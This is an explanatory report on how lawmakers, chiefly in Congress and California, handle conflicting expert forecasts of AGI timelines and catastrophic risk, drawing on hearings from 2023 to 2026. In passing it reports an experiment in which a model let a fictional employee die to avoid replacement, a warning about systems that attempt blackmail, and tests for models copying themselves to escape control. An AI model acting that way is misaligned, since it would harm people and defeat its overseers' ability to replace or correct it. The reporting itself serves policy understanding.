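# How lawmakers weigh conflicting expert forecasts about transformative AI

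## Forecasts of transformative AI and how they reach lawmakers

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters disagree about when it will come and how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Some expect transformative AI within a year or two, and others expect it around the middle of the century. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have received these forecasts through hearings, private briefings and open letters. Most of them have to vote without being able to check the technical reasoning behind the forecasts.

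Almost every forecast also uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Superintelligence is AI better than the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. A timeline forecast gives a date, or a probability by a date, for a stated level of AI capability. A risk forecast gives the probability that AI causes a stated harm, such as human extinction, by a stated date. Forecasters often leave out the capability level, the harm or the date, so two experts can seem to contradict each other when they have answered different questions.

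### What the forecasters are forecasting

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "I do think we're there" about the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test. Other people date AGI differently, as Musser found in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks it came years ago with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks it has not come yet, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text.

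In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) before asking its panel when it would arrive. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Under the institute's definition, AGI is a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI more loosely, as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'* (2026).

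Some forecasters discuss other milestones instead of AGI. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who testified to Congress in 2026. They argued over an "intelligence explosion", a sudden acceleration that might follow once AI systems design and train their successors. Earlier that month, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board, about a superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government.

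Risk forecasts vary just as much in what they cover. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made headlines in September 2026 by putting the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Irving (2026) gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.

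| Forecaster | Event | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, strict definition | 80% before 2100; if it comes, median year 2050, middle half of the range 2039 to 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if it comes, median year 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI, broad human-level cognition | Two to three years | Kanchwala |
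| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year | Patel |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |
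| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Over 10% within a decade | CBS News |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, no date | About 50% | Irving |

The expert panel's median date of 2050 applies only if most of the panel agrees, before 2100, that AGI exists. Panelists first estimated the probability of that agreement. Multiplying the medians, which is a rough procedure, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The condition is easily lost when others cite the date. For example, Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to grade AGI predictions, gives 2050 as the panel's median date without mentioning the condition.

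The same experts expect large effects well before then. The institute asked them to place the AI of 2040, ten years before the median AGI year, on a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. They gave an average probability of 35% to the level of electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. They therefore saw about a one-in-three chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's. Most of the experts (57.5%) and superforecasters (69.8%) expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

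The figure commonly cited for outright scepticism about the technology comes from a March 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI. Of 475 researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The survey is old for this field, and it asked only about one method, so someone could doubt that scaling will suffice and still expect AGI soon by another route. A newer survey asked about policy and found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. In a speech, that result could easily be mistaken for a risk forecast, though it gives neither a date nor a probability.

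### Why they disagree

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters define terms such as AGI differently. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree completely about what today's models can and cannot do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Even one forecaster's estimates can lead to two very different headlines. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

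Evidence accounts for more, and it has been changing. Among people who answered the institute's 2040 question in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact about twice as much as the experts did, from a lower starting point. The institute also asked for the length of the software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI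 by 2030 was a real possibility, so he is hardly neutral, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

Forecasters also disagree about models of progress, and more benchmark results may not do much to settle this. Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that, even with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, better AI systems would use that supply more efficiently to do AI research, producing still better systems, and that this loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stops. The result might be ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify high confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, and expects today's weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, to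 fade as progress speeds up.

The loop's strength is a crux, a question whose answer would change the minds of people who disagree. Sceptical and worried forecasters have searched for such questions together in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. Nobody has yet observed a fully automated loop, and Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates each claim about self-improvement, superintelligence or rapid transformation into a view of AI's direction and a view of its speed and scale. A legislator can therefore accept the direction without knowing whether a particular bill is urgent.

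The last source of disagreement is values and interests. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not hugely far apart and that either one calls for a serious plan, yet Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Part of their disagreement must come from how each weighs the downsides of acting early against those of acting late. Interests can have a more direct influence. Huang sells the chips that AI companies train on, and an announcement that AGI has arrived may help his business. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is also suspicious of the pessimists inside the industry. She says that no data support their extinction percentages and that these figures distract from what is really going on.

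### The routes into a legislature

News coverage is the widest route by which forecasts reach lawmakers, and probably the least reliable. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", but Shendruk, while attacking the number, changed this to "by 2030". In October 2026, Voss reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034, but that revision was from January. By April, according to Lee's table, Kokotajlo expected AI to take over the coding at AI companies in 2028, which is a different milestone, and in November he was talking about automated research in 2027. An aide who searched for his view in October could have found a forecast that was nine months out of date.

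Open letters go directly to the government. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter makes a loose forecast, "a real risk" that capabilities outrun human understanding or control, but gives no probability or date, which presumably made it easier to sign. Its weight comes from who signed and how many. Books can work in a similar way. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

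Forecasts also reach lawmakers by less visible routes. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes several of them in *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a guide last updated in 2006. Lobbyists and interest groups get involved at the hearing stage to frame an issue early. Committees hold seminars and roundtables where members and staff can question experts informally, and they can vote to close a formal hearing to the public for reasons specified in House rules. Congress also receives official reports from the research service, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office, which makes its own economic forecasts. Committee staff condense much of this material into memos and briefing books, so a member may see only a one-line summary of a forecast, with a number that someone else selected.

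Party colleagues matter because most members do not sit on the committee that heard the evidence, so the AI expert they rely on is often another politician. The guide quotes a congressional scholar describing the assumption that "the experts — the committee members" have scrutinised a bill before it reaches the floor.

### How a committee hearing works

A House hearing begins when the committee chair, who generally controls the schedule, decides to hold one. Staff often write a preliminary memo on the scope, the possible witnesses and the expected outcome. They then identify candidates and often interview them, but only people the chair invites can testify. According to the guide, a committee sometimes tries to represent all reasonable points of view and sometimes invites only witnesses with particular views. Political scientists have studied witness selection, most usefully in hearings on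 climate change.

The minority party is guaranteed a modest share of witnesses. If a majority of its committee members ask before the hearing ends, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day. *House Committee Hearings* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that they rarely invoke this rule; it serves mainly as a fallback in negotiations, and in most hearings the majority agrees to invite some of the minority's choices. The chair still sets the date of any extra day and decides whether witnesses appear singly or in panels. According to a 2011 guide by the House Rules Committee Democrats, some committees gave the minority a third of the witness slots and others gave it one per panel. The proportion of sceptics at the witness table therefore reflects a bargain between the parties rather than the proportion of sceptics among AI researchers.

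Witnesses submit a written statement, usually one to three days before the hearing, and staff use it to draft questions. Witnesses from outside government must also disclose federal grants and contracts. In 2006 that rule did not cover a salary or shares from a private company, which would be more informative for most AI witnesses, but the House has since widened it. At the hearing, each witness summarises the statement aloud in about five minutes. Committees commonly seat witnesses with diverging views on the same panel, and may order them so that one can rebut another. Members then question them under a five-minute rule, which some committees do not strictly enforce. Staff can send further questions afterwards, and the committee usually prints the record.

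Five minutes of questioning leaves a witness little time to explain a conditional forecast. Patel opened his podcast interview with Kokotajlo by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within the next few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that humans would probably lose control to misaligned AI unless somebody substantially slowed the companies down. He had the rest of a long podcast to explain the difference. A witness may have to spend a member's entire turn on it, if the member allows the correction at all.

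Members also hold hearings for reasons that have little to do with learning, so a hearing can succeed without changing any member's estimates. One reason the guide lists is the "political message" a committee wishes to send. A hearing also shows how strongly people support a proposal, attracts reporters and builds a public record that supporters can cite later. A bill that reaches the floor without a hearing is likely to draw sharp criticism. Most witnesses regard an invitation as a chance to publicise their views.

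### Judging the experts without judging the arguments

A lawmaker who wants to learn may hear Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether automated research will speed up further research, but she cannot work out who is right. She can judge the two men instead, though the usual ways of judging experts work badly here.

Lawmakers cannot use credentials to choose between them, or between most of the other people in the table above. They cannot yet use track records either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts necessarily have no record of predicting AGI. Todd's scorecard is the nearest substitute, and it covers 18 months of progress in capabilities. It provides some evidence about who understands the trend, but almost none about extinction.

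Survey results depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. According to the review, surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and different framings of a question produce substantially different results. In 2023, the median AI researcher put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5%. More than two years later, organisers of a public event at Harvard on AI risk put a similar question to the self-selected audience before the event began, and the median answer was around 50%. The researchers' answers can also be accurately summarised by either their median of 5% or their mean of 16.2%, so an advocate can choose between them.

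Lawmakers can also consider forecasters' motives, which politicians are used to judging. Company leaders have the most obvious reason to exaggerate how fast AI is moving, so a sensible legislator would discount what they say. By Todd's count, they were only slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done better than one who trusted the superforecasters.

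## Congress hears AI forecasts, 2023 to spring 2026

Between May 2023 and April 2026, witnesses told Congress that AI would match or surpass people in anywhere from about 18 months to about 50 years. Members seldom asked one forecaster to answer another. They usually accepted a forecast or let it pass, then turned to a subject they already cared about, such as elections, songwriters, power stations or China, though there were exceptions, mostly concerning jobs.

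### May 2023: a question about extinction becomes a question about jobs

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising current AI. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, read Altman's own description of superhuman machine intelligence back to him: "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Before Altman could reply, Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, "which is really my biggest nightmare".

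Altman answered the question about jobs by saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a tool rather than a creature, and that the jobs of the future would be better. Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment, and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong". He gave no probability or date and did not mention extinction. Blumenthal thanked him, and Josh Hawley, who spoke next, asked whether language models could be used to manipulate voters. Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

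The senators had two timelines to compare. Marcus said AGI was not close and offered 50 years as a rough figure. Altman said it might take a long time, and later said much more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Blumenthal came closest to following up when he asked Marcus how soon AI would be self-aware. Marcus said he had no idea, but that AI much better at improving itself could arrive in two years or in 20. Blumenthal then turned to which uses of AI Congress should ban.

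Altman and Marcus differed on timelines, but this mattered less than one might expect because they wanted much the same law. Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power stations, which nobody may build without a licence, and Altman and Marcus both agreed that AI needed a licensing agency. Montgomery, who had said nothing about when AGI would come, instead preferred rules for particular uses, enforced mostly by existing regulators.

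John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and then to name two or three reforms. Their answers were some of the most specific of the hearing. Altman proposed licences for models above a capability threshold, tests for dangerous abilities such as escaping a company's control by copying themselves, and independent audits. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency that could recall products, and money for safety research. Kennedy did not ask how likely his assumption was. He hardly needed an estimate to draw up a list of reforms, but a legislator would need one to decide how much to spend on them.

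Other senators raised their own concerns. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would pay Garth Brooks if an AI imitated his songs. Amy Klobuchar asked about local newspapers and thanked Marcus for helping to make the case for her bill on the subject. Several senators returned to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hawley read out a list of AI's possible harms that included lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections, but not extinction. He then asked, "Did I miss anything?"

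Near the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman approved of their spending most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to make time for later ones too.

### July 2023: three worried witnesses

The same subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) lists the witnesses as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three had signed the extinction statement, so the panel had nobody like Marcus to say that AGI was far off.

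The forecasts were also more definite. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI systems might supply the missing knowledge that keeps most people from carrying out a large biological attack. Bengio said that researchers who had once thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away now believed it could come within a few years or decades. Amodei's forecast concerns a different event, people using a biological weapon, and could come true without anything resembling AGI. Russell gave no date. In his written statement, reprinted in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he asked how people could forever keep power over entities that would eventually become more powerful than humans.

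Accounts of the hearing emphasize different topics. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes a surprising amount of discussion of existential risk. *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted more such discussion, commends the senators for it. The senators' own offices led with other topics. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, begins its account of his questions with immediate threats to elections. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, opens with Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and offshored jobs, and does not mention in that opening the possibility of losing control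 of AI.

### Closed forums and former insiders

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried another format. His AI Insight Forums began on 13 September 2023, the day after the hearing that Miller (2023) covers in *Transcript*. Schumer kept the press and the public out, which may have let participants speak more freely. He told reporters that he asked at the first forum whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone raised a hand. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe can agree on that with people who expect only modest improvements to existing products.

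One session that December dealt with alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Participants submitted written statements, but without a transcript outsiders cannot check which probabilities they gave aloud or what the senators did with them. In May 2024, after months of expert discussion, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap. They noted that people disagreed about what AGI meant and urged Senate committees to define it better. They also urged the committees to assess how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, which would mean comparing forecasts.

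Blumenthal and Hawley held their subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress on 17 September 2024, with former insiders from AI companies as witnesses, according to the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. One witness, William Saunders, had worked at OpenAI for three years. He wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the company defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He thought such a system could plausibly exist in as little as three years.

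A senator can use a forecast that has both a definition and a date, but few witnesses in these years supplied both. Saunders's date was only the early end of his range. "Plausible in three years" could mean a 10% chance by then or a 60% chance. Blumenthal contrasted older talk of 10 or 20 years with a newer prediction of one to three, and treated the change as a reason to act. A year earlier, he and Hawley had published a framework for AI legislation that included licensing, so the shorter timeline added urgency to a position they already held.

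The witnesses also stressed that it was not too late to act, according to an attendee's account, Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*. Advocates who present short timelines to lawmakers usually have to say something like this, because a member who thinks the outcome is already settled has no reason to vote for any measure.

### Altman and licensing

By 2025 Altman, the best-known supporter of licensing, had changed his position. In May 2023 he had told Kennedy that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, and had agreed with Graham that the agency should be able to revoke licences. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to AGI rather than for existing models. He thought the government should treat that approach as seriously as it treated other very powerful technologies.

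On 8 May 2025 Sam Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race. Altman said it would be disastrous.

Altman had not pushed back his forecast. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The case for licensing should have grown stronger by the reasoning he gave Hirono. He may have concluded that requiring approval before release would not work in practice, and Cruz's question described an unattractive version of that requirement. The new administration was also hostile to AI regulation. Altman had already raised the worry about competition in 2023, when Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an AI agency. The first danger he named was that it might slow American industry and let China or someone else move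 ahead.

In 2023 Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, called it historic that large companies were pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman's reversal makes such requests less convincing as evidence that a company believes its own warnings. It also shows that a witness's forecast may be a poor guide to the law he will support two years later.

### June 2025: eighteen months and a race with China

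The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held its AI hearing on 25 June 2025. The committee subtitled it "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", taking a position before the witnesses testified. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), covers 100 minutes with three witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a former Pentagon official; and Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist.

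Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a television clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and then a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the machines were a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. Although nobody controls the machines in the film, his warning was about China, which he said was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and would use it to "surveil and suppress us".

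Krishnamoorthi also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and announced a bill, the AGI Safety Act, that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. But he questioned Clark mostly about a Chinese chatbot's advice on anorexia, Chinese data storage and chip exports, and did not ask when AGI would arrive or how anyone would establish that it was safe. He ended with an Anthropic experiment in which a model let a fictional employee die to avoid being replaced.

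Clark had already given a date. He said that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He repeated the forecast through the morning in varying forms:

| Asked by | Subject | Clark's timing |
|---|---|---|
| Darin LaHood | A moratorium on state AI laws | "Truly transformative technology" at the end of 2026 |
| Seth Moulton | Leaving states free to regulate | Very powerful systems within "single-digit years" |
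| Jill Tokuda | Companies paying for infrastructure | A conversation about changes to society in three or four years |
| Ro Khanna | When safety tests should be ready | Powerful AI at the end of 2026 or early 2027 |

These answers are compatible if a company builds such a system in 2026 and society feels the full effects some years later. But lawmakers would need quite different legislation for an 18-month timeline than for a nine-year one, and nobody asked which one Clark meant.

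Nobody disputed Clark's date either. Mahnken had opened by saying that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop. Beall said that nobody knew the timeline, but reported a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced systems might come sooner than anyone was prepared for. No member asked Mahnken whether he thought Clark's date was reasonable. Mahnken's uncertainty became the subject only once, and it counted against him. Moulton asked which norms an international agreement on AI should contain, and Mahnken replied that the world was far from one because nobody knew how AI would unfold. Moulton, who was short of time, began to say "If you don't have an answer" and moved on to what the first steps should be.

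Members used the forecast in arguments they had ready before Clark spoke, and the short timeline made those arguments sound more urgent. LaHood asked whether letting states regulate AI would slow the country down. That week Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Clark replied that the technology was about 18 months away, so there had to be a federal solution. He told Moulton, who opposed the moratorium, that because time was so short, Congress should keep the option of state action if no federal law came. Moulton hoped that this would inform his colleagues' votes. Ritchie Torres spoke of a race to superintelligence and then defended clean energy tax credits, which the pending budget bill would have all but repealed.

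Khanna was the only member who treated the date as a deadline. He asked whether high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early to decide because the tests did not yet exist. Khanna asked when they needed to exist, and Clark said ideally within a year, before powerful AI arrived. On Clark's schedule, that left Congress perhaps six months to make the tests compulsory. Khanna then moved on to questions about jobs.

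### Johnson, Moran and Tokuda

Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He immediately concluded, "We have got to win," and then asked about the location of data centres. His conclusion follows if the danger is that a rival gets the technology first, but winning sooner might increase the danger of losing control of it, which Beall had also warned about.

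Johnson, however, came closest that morning to cross-examining the witnesses. He thought safety and speed were in conflict and asked Clark how much safety would hold the country back in the race. Clark said he had seen no trade-off so far, and argued that safety helps sell AI as airbags and seat belts help sell cars. "I want to believe you are right," Johnson said, adding that Clark was an expert and he was not. He then asked Mahnken, who said that too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down. The two experts contradicted each other, and Johnson had no time to explore why. Clark's company sells AI and advertises its safety, while Mahnken's field is military competition. Neither witness cited evidence about how safety work affects speed.

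Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked how the United States could best harness automated AI research while keeping it from China. Clark warned that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its own successor. Moran also asked what red line America could not let China cross. Beall said it was automated research itself, the point at which a system could take control of its own development. That line applies to American laboratories as much as to Chinese ones. Moran agreed that it was critical, apparently without noticing that he was accepting a limit on the capability he had asked how to harness. He finished by saying that the country had to win the race.

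Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether everyone would be in danger if China or Russia lost control of its advanced AI systems, even if the United States had its own under control. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. This line of questioning fitted the hearing's theme least well. If the answer is yes, being ahead offers limited protection, and a country has reason to care about its rival's safety measures. Tokuda had spent most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, and she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

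*Washington is waking up to AGI*, a report that week in the newsletter Transformer, quoted Tokuda and Johnson as signs of an awareness that would have been unthinkable months before. The praise is partly fair, because members knew about automated research and loss of control, a risk Hawley had not listed in 2023. The report also acknowledged that the hearing was mainly about beating China. But members did little to decide how far to believe the forecasters, which is harder than knowing what worries them.

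### September 2025: rival dates in one room

On 17 September 2025, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, cited Clark's forecast at another hearing, before a House Oversight subcommittee, as evidence of how soon transformative AI might arrive (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, had opened with a fair summary of the dispute, saying that some experts thought AGI or the "singularity" was a few years away and others thought it was decades away, if possible at all.

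This time the witnesses disagreed, and Hammond gave reasons that a member could have tested. He said the length of tasks AI agents could complete was doubling every four to seven months. GPT-5 managed tasks that took human engineers two hours and 17 minutes, so after two more doublings, in eight to 14 months, AI would manage tasks that take a full working day. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution was "far more skeptical of AGI" and of existential threats for the foreseeable future, because too little was known. Kinsey Fabrizio, who heads a trade association for technology companies, talked about products already on sale.

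Mace told Hammond that Elon Musk expected the singularity as early as 2026. Hammond defined the singularity as the point when AI systems can build their own successors. He called 2026 "pretty aggressive" but expected something like the singularity this decade, and he leaned towards 2029. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI for that same year, 2029. When asked for his biggest concern, Hammond named losing control of AI systems, or powerful capabilities spreading faster than institutions could adapt. Mace then turned to hacking and stolen medical records, and did not ask Turner Lee why she doubted Hammond's trend.

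John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, asked the whole panel for dates. He began by wrongly telling Hammond that Hammond had predicted the singularity for 2026, a date Hammond had just called aggressive. Turner Lee thought it would take longer and found the idea somewhat hypothetical. Fabrizio agreed, and neither named a year. After less than a minute comparing forecasts, McGuire moved on to a yes-or-no question about whether China was using AI to manipulate its people. He used much of his remaining time to argue for fossil fuels and nuclear power over solar panels.

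Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, took an intelligence explosion more seriously than most. He read out the mathematician I. J. Good's argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so would be the last invention people need to make. He asked Hammond for recent examples of AI improving itself. Minutes later he compared AI with the tractor, which made each farmer more productive but still needed a farmer. Good's argument implies that this comparison stops working at some point. Burlison did not say whether he expected Good's argument or the tractor comparison to hold, or for how long.

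Members pressed harder on jobs. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, said chief executives were warning that AI would take 30% of the workforce by 2045, and asked Fabrizio whether it would. She replied that AI would create new jobs and improve existing ones. In the second round, Crane raised a prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would go within one to five years. Fabrizio doubted that they would disappear, and Crane reminded her that people had once told coal miners to learn to code. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had held a job fair expecting to meet laid-off federal workers, but he met even more computing students and graduates who could not find work.

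A job fair is a small, unrepresentative sample and can't be used to measure how much of the trouble is due to AI. Still, Subramanyam had some evidence of his own to counter Fabrizio's optimism, and he told his colleagues not to play down the losses. Members had no comparable evidence about AGI, so they had to accept a witness's predicted date or change the subject.

### April 2026: "our own destruction"

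By the following spring, members were raising the largest risks themselves. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a low-key roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the office of Rep. Dave Min, a participant, describes the discussion. James Walkinshaw worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. McGuire, who had asked for dates in September, now feared that a model might block American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Yassamin Ansari raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's energy consumption. Others asked about pornographic fakes and how to attract AI firms to their districts.

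Anthropic's Mythos alarmed several lawmakers. The company was offering the model only to selected customers because of its apparent ability to defeat conventional cybersecurity. Lawmakers seem to have found a warning about an existing product easier to take in than a predicted date for a future one. Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules, and imagined the house on fire in ten years.

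Crane went furthest, asking whether anyone on the panel believed, "in any way", that humanity might be engineering its own destruction through the AI race. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models worked.

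Crane asked whether destruction was possible, and Atkinson replied that he did not expect it. Someone who put the risk at 5%, the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey, could have answered yes to Crane's question and still agreed with all of Atkinson's reply.

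## State legislatures and the demand for evidence of harm

In 2024 California's legislators had to vote on a bill about AI models that nobody had built yet. Members of Congress could hear forecasts without acting on them, but the Californians had to decide whether a predicted danger justified new legal duties. The bill's critics in Congress argued that lawmakers should act on harms for which they had evidence. These critics and the bill's supporters disagreed about what counts as evidence and what a legislature should do while it waits for more.

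### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. That was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The committee called these models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

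Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes a model committed on its own. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. The state attorney general could have sued after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, seeking up to 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

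The computing threshold was itself a forecast about which models would be dangerous. The committee admitted that models above the threshold might turn out to be harmless and that smaller ones might one day be capable of critical harm. Its amendments therefore let a new state agency change the threshold starting in 2027.

### Letters for and against

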